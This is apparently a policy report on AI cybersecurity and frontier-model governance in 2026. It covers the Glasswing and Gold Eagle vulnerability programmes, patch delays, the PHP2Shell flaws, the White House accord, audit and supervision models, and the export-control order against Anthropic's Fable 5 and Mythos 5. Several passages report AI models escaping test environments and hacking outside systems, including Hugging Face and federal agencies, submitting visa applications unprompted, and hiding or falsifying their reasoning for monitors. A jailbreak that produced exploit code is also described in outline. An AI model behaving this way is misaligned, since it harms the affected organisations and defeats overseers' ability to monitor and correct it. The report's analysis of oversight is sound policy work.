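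The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it belongs to the Treasury, has support from the Pentagon and CISA, and also uses models such as Mythos to look for flaws. In August CISA released software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that valid reports then go to VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating repairs.

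Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). CISA has more power over civilian federal agencies, which must follow its directives. After the executive order, it steered them towards fixing the flaws that attackers could most easily exploit, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). In August, California announced its own defence programme, covering state systems and critical infrastructure.

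Reports differ on whether Gold Eagle also controls who gets a new model early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists would need government approval through Gold Eagle. The White House denied that it approves releases. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the clearinghouse as separate from the review of new models. The order's text supports that reading because it covers the choice of trusted partners in a different section.

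GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* stresses that companies need to trust Gold Eagle before they will tell it about flaws in their products. A central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any spy. The Treasury also had to consult the NSA when setting up the clearinghouse, and the NSA can use such flaws to break into foreign networks. A 2015 law gives companies that share information some legal protection, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior official told The Record and other reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

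### Many flaws found, few fixed

By 22 May Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed, but Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

The record is worse for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, the updates that repair flaws.

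Anthropic noted that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its finder makes it public. Several months later, the situation had improved only a little. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the 26,153 findings that Anthropic then reported with its public ledger. The ledger contained 2,736 findings and listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but even Anthropic's higher figure is under 2 per cent of everything the model had flagged.

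Garrity also doubts Anthropic's estimate that 91.4 per cent of checked findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. This comparison is misleading because slow repairs keep the number of fixed flaws low whether or not the findings are accurate. The withdrawn findings make up 9 per cent of the ledger, about what Anthropic's estimate would predict, though most entries are still unresolved. Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious.

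In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust it while withholding details. Publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, so the company has a good reason to wait, but only until users have installed a patch.

Gold Eagle's launch announcement gave no figures for flaws found or fixed. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster (2026), in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, that federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws in a CISA catalogue, which lists more than 1,600 that attackers are known to have used. "Coordination does not create the engineers", he said. Experts consulted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, also found the government's promises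 overblown, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. That would be useful to teams that cannot fix every flaw at once.

### Is a head start enough?

The case for early access depends on four premises: defenders get the model first, they find the flaws attackers would find, they patch them in time, and attackers do not get a similar model meanwhile.

About 200 defending organisations get access first, but they are a tiny share of those that need protection. Many are software makers, so their repairs also protect everyone who installs the updates. A rural hospital with weak passwords benefits less, because a browser update won't fix its passwords. Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Industry groups can also pass on warnings.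 WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* says the group takes part in Gold Eagle and will share what it learns with water utilities.

Defenders and attackers with similar models probably find many of the same flaws, though nobody has measured how many. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so different people can clearly find the same flaw. But attackers need only one flaw that defenders missed. They also don't need a frontier model to exploit old flaws that their targets never fixed.

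The premise about patching is the weakest. Suppose a patch exists and half of the systems still exposed install it every 20 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is 0.5^(*t*/20). After 30 days, the maximum length of the government's review, that is 0.5^1.5, or about 35 per cent. But somebody has to write the patch first, and Anthropic found that this took two weeks on average for serious flaws. The table shows the effect of this delay.

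| Days after a defender finds the flaw | Still open if the patch is ready at once | Still open if the patch takes 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 62% | 100% |
| 30 | 35% | 57% |
| 60 | 13% | 20% |
| 120 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. If a partner had found a flaw on the first day and the patch had taken the average time, the flaw would still have been unpatched when the public got the model. Companies that repair their own code can be faster. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, without having to wait for volunteers. Even after a patch is released, some systems will stay vulnerable because their owners never install updates.

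The ability to find flaws spreads, but the delay may be long enough to help defenders. UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. In the example, four months would leave only 2.5 per cent of systems open to attack. Kimi K3, which became available to users 100 days after Glasswing began, was much weaker than the best American models at attacking browsers. A head start of several months could therefore be enough if people reported and repaired flaws promptly, but most of Glasswing's findings had not even reached a maintainer after nearly five months.

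Theft of a model could leave defenders no time to prepare, and wider early access makes theft more likely. Governments therefore have to balance guarding models against preparing defenders. Early access is easiest to justify for organisations whose repairs protect many others.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. The figures suggest governments should do the same. Paying maintainers to write and test patches would probably protect more people than finding another 10,000 flaws.

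### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its developers repaired two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

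The defenders lost their lead before the flaws were patched. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked and that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before PHP released its patches. Mass activity began shortly after the release. This is a common problem because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

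According to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the underlying bug for two years. If AI had found the bug earlier, it would not necessarily have been fixed earlier, because the team still had to recognise how dangerous it was and find the time to fix it.

Many website operators, including government agencies and media organisations, responded quickly, and sites around the world went offline on 21 October. Popular AI (2026) cautions in *PHP2Shell* that this does not mean the sites had been hacked. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports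 of mass exploitation.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the precautions worked. Ordinary patching probably doesn't fully explain it. At the pace in the example, 84 per cent of servers would still have been unpatched after five days, though operators surely moved faster in an emergency. Taking a site offline protects it until a patch is ready, but a hospital or a power company can't close for a few days.

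That also makes resilience, the ability to keep essential services running when computers fail, important. In November, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said concern about AI-discovered flaws might have overshadowed resilience (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). CISA was also losing experience. Two days after the PHP patches, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported the departure of Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had presented Gold Eagle to the press, was also leaving in November after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026).

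### After the Hugging Face break-in

Governments responded to the July attack on Hugging Face mostly with investigations and lawsuits, such as the FTC's inquiry and California's suit, and senators pressed for mandatory testing. By early December, none of these steps had forced OpenAI to change how it isolates models during tests.

Federal agencies had their own reason to take an interest. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

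The government's two security tasks, as it had defined them, would not have prevented the attack. Protecting weights keeps thieves out of a developer's systems, but in this case the developer's own models escaped. Early access could not have prepared Hugging Face, because the models were experimental and their developer had not yet offered them to partners. The June memorandum allows officials to run joint exercises with developers, which could test whether a model can escape. But developers would have to volunteer, and the memorandum does not require them to tell the government or a victim when a model escapes.

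## Supervision that continues after release

Supervision means that an overseer keeps receiving information about a company and can ask it to make changes. A test before release covers only one version of one model. Bank regulators return to the same bank year after year because it keeps making new loans. Frontier developers likewise keep training, changing and using models, including some they never offer to anyone else.

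### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates to Axios and said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

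The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But public events support them on two points. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but that does not resolve the concern about models it uses and never releases. Anthropic responded more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility starts in training and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

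A developer that never gives outsiders access to a model has no release to submit for review under Executive Order 14409. A company that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell can therefore keep it from government testers without refusing any request, while its own staff use it every day.

A single test might also reveal little about such a model. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for monitors. A supervisor with months of records could at least compare what a model wrote with what it did.

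### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, does cover models in training. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

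The wording about hacking followed a series of accidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

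On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team has limited use if executives can ignore it. Under the accord, such a team would also report to the board committee, which is an improvement if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive.

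The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force follows up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold reported that the task force also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

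Two days earlier, news had emerged of the task force's first action, which was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). According to a State Department spokesman, this was a response to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Congress has not passed a law requiring such reports, although the FRONTIER Act would, so compliance depends mostly on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

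### Dates without penalties

The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

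Awkwardly, the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The controls must also monitor models in "critical areas" that nobody had fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Semafor's account. Because the standards are internal, a company could set itself an easy one and pass.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty under the accord for missing a date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems right, since outsiders can now at least see whether a company is late. But the task force's 120 days end in mid-February, less than two weeks after the last deadline.

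Each company hires and presumably pays its own auditor, who reports to the board committee. The signatories say the audits will give customers and the public confidence, but the published text does not commit them to sharing the report with either group or with the government.

Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but she describes the gap accurately.

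An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Industrial plants there had hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, checked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

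The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Still, the six companies could copy most of the changes by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. They may need these changes more than the Gujarati plants did, because an inspector can catch a false smoke reading by measuring again, while two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model's controls are adequate.

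### What companies must report

California's SB 53 has required developers to report accidents since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them to do so from 1 January 2027.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police |
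| RAISE Act | Much the same events, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

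The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, sets more precise deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer that follows the code sends a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

These laws cover disasters better than near misses. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The heading on deception could cover some of the other cases, but not if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. The law therefore probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of the 80-odd losses of control it disclosed to California, although a supervisor would want such warnings.

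Beyond its incident rules, SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is the closest thing in American law to supervision of unreleased models. But developers assess the risk and write the summaries themselves, and the law gives the office no right to inspect the models.

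California should produce the first official totals, because it must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of the incidents in January 2027. The EU's AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish a count.

### Bank examiners

American bank examiners have much of what the accord leaves out. They visit most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have teams assigned to them all year. Examiners can see a bank's internal records, rate it from 1 to 5 on matters such as capital, loan quality and management, and tell it what to fix. If the bank does not comply, regulators can fine it, issue binding orders or remove its executives.

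There is good evidence that closer supervision makes banks safer. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with banks of the same size elsewhere that do not. The closely supervised banks had safer loans and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. Some other difference between the two groups could explain these results.

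John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied what happened when supervision suddenly weakened. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. The associations it oversaw then took more risks, and more of them failed. The collapse of oil prices also hurt the region, which complicates the comparison, but the move was unrelated to how risky the lenders were.

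Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems. Those supervisors had legal powers that no American official has over a frontier developer's internal models.

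### Resident nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear power, goes further and stations at least two inspectors at each operating plant. They have offices on site, and the plant's owner must let them go wherever its regular employees can, without delay. Owners pay for the inspectors through fees but cannot choose or dismiss them.

Nuclear plants also have to report events that hurt nobody. An owner must tell the NRC about a declared emergency within an hour, and about most unplanned automatic shutdowns within four hours. A reactor with more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation gets extra inspections. American reactors shut down unexpectedly much less often than they did in the early 1980s, but training and equipment also improved, so nobody can say how much the resident inspectors contributed.

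Inspectors on site do not catch everything. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding in the pressure. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had drafted an order to shut the plant for checks by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did so in large part to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

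The nuclear industry has also tried self-policing. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and report confidentially to their executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The owner replaced its leaders only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute is widely credited with raising standards, but unlike the accord's auditors, it had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

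### The risk of getting too close

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Continuous supervision may increase this risk, because the same people meet every week and the regulator depends on the company's goodwill for quick answers. A 2009 review by David Beim, a finance professor, found that before the financial crisis, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had often deferred to the banks they supervised.

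Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) measured leniency by comparing state and federal examiners, who take turns at the same banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, and banks in states with lenient examiners failed more often. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy and a shortage of resources seemed to explain more of the leniency. If the same is true of AI, banning regulators from taking jobs with developers would help less than independent funding and an overseer that does not also have to promote the industry.

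The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant. It can rotate them among more than 50 sites, but an AI supervisor would oversee only a handful of developers, so its inspectors would soon be working again with people they knew.

### What AI oversight still lacks

AI supervisors have no settled measure comparable to a bank's capital ratio or a reactor's count of unplanned shutdowns. Tests of dangerous abilities go out of date within months, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Without a settled measure, it is hard for a supervisor to show that a requested change is necessary, or for a company to show that it has done enough.

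Staff are also scarce. CAISI has $10 million a year, while the NRC spent more than $900 million a year in the mid-2020s. The NRC regulates far more sites, but a frontier developer changes its models much faster than a power company changes its reactors.

The power to compel developers is missing mainly in the United States. Congress could pass a single law giving an American agency powers like the EU AI Office's and extending them to internal models, but good measures will take years of research.

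A supervisor could do useful work before those measures exist. Nuclear inspectors spend much of their time on basic questions, such as whether a pump works or whether someone has answered an alarm. An inspector at an AI developer could ask whether a test environment can reach the internet and who is watching the agents at night. Answering these questions doesn't require a theory of alignment, and both are relevant to the July accidents at OpenAI and UK AISI.

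## The order that took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models so abruptly that the company switched both off the same evening. Regulators that find a fault usually give the company time to fix it. Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

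### Three days on the market

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

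The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company, who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had no earlier warning of a security threat. The administration describes the same events as a refusal. An official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts can be true if, as Herrera and Nolan's timeline suggests, the request, the calls and the deadline all came on one Friday.

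The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

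Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The order arrived on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter bearing that date, and Anthropic announced its arrival that evening. Some reports give the wrong date. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 access* puts the order on a Thursday, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* gives "Friday (June 13)", although 13 June was a Saturday.

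### What officials knew

The government had learned of Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's account of 30 June, Fable 5 had identified a number of software flaws in that report and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, called the flaws few, minor and already known, and did not mention any exploit code. This omission made the finding look milder than it was, because exploit code helps an attacker more than a description of the flaw does.

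Anthropic's later tests still support its main point. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as much more serious. Rozenshtein quotes him as writing that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials published no evidence for this when they restricted the models.

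In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's work could have justified taking Fable 5 off the market.

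The jailbreak also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already lacked the relevant safeguards. Other concerns may explain this better. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

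A more alarming report claimed that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. The evidence suggests that Amazon's finding triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed access to Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The annex covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved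 the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

He lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
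| 26 June | No customers | Approval for more than 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to look for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

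None of these terms concerns nationality. The repair applied to every user, even though the order had barred foreigners. This suggests that the government was concerned about what anyone could do with the model, and used export law because it was the quickest tool available.

### What an is-informed letter does

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for civilian technology that could also have military uses. BIS administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. It usually publishes a rule that lists which items need a licence and for which destinations, so every exporter can read it.

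An is-informed letter is much faster. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, and the requirement applies at once, without public comment. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their agreement to send a letter. Kessler confirmed that no such review took place before the letter to Anthropic.

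Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS send a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the claim a factual basis, but the law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person. The department could argue that a Chinese spy might pose as a Canadian customer, but a spy could pose as an American customer just as easily, and the order did not restrict Americans.

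The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits a worldwide order better because it does not depend on a list of countries, but it also calls for an interagency process and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Lutnick had followed that process and, if not, why he could skip it. Kessler replied in July that is-informed letters need no interagency review. That describes how BIS normally uses them, but it does not settle whether this section allows BIS to skip the review.

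### Is using a model online an export?

Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule plausibly covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair a faulty safeguard.

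Ordinary users receive answers to their prompts, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided the user received none of the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Representatives would have had little reason to pass it if they thought BIS already had that power.

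Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares Fable with ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. The department would likely argue that foreign developers could copy Fable 5 through distillation, a real risk that Anthropic itself has complained about. But if the possibility of laborious copying does not make object code a deemed export, it probably doesn't make a chatbot one either.

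The department has a better argument about the models' answers. The regulations control information needed to develop or use certain items, which may include tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information does reach the user, so sending it to a foreigner could count as an export. This would support a ban on dangerous answers, but Lutnick banned all foreign use, including help with a school essay. His letter also did not identify which controlled items the models would help anyone build.

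The department had a good legal case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter's text, and he too doubted that remote use is an export.

### Published software and free speech

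The regulations exempt published software, which anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. The exemption fits Fable 5 imperfectly, because anyone could use the model but nobody could download or share it, and it hardly fits Mythos 5 at all. It still creates a problem for the government. If letting people use a model counts as giving them the software, Anthropic gave Fable 5 to the whole public on 9 June, which looks a lot like publishing it.

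The exemption most helps developers that publish their weights. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have not faced export restrictions so far, partly because governments cannot contain them after release.

The constitutional objection goes back to the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one in his favour. The majority treated his source code as expression. It found that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they required permission before speaking, without clear standards, firm deadlines or adequate court review. The full court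 later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent. The government also loosened its rules. Another appeals court recognised source code as speech in *Junger v. Daley*.

EFF, the digital rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. Lutnick's letter had some of the faults that the judges criticised in 1999, since it set no end date and did not say what would earn a licence. But Anthropic, unlike Bernstein, was not trying to publish code. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that restricting online access to a model would still be a prior restraint. Their view makes sense if the protected speech is the text that users send and receive.

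As with GPT-5.6, the government would reply that it was regulating a dangerous function. That would be a good defence of an order to block help with hacking, but it is a poor one here because the order also stopped a foreign lawyer in New York from drafting a contract.

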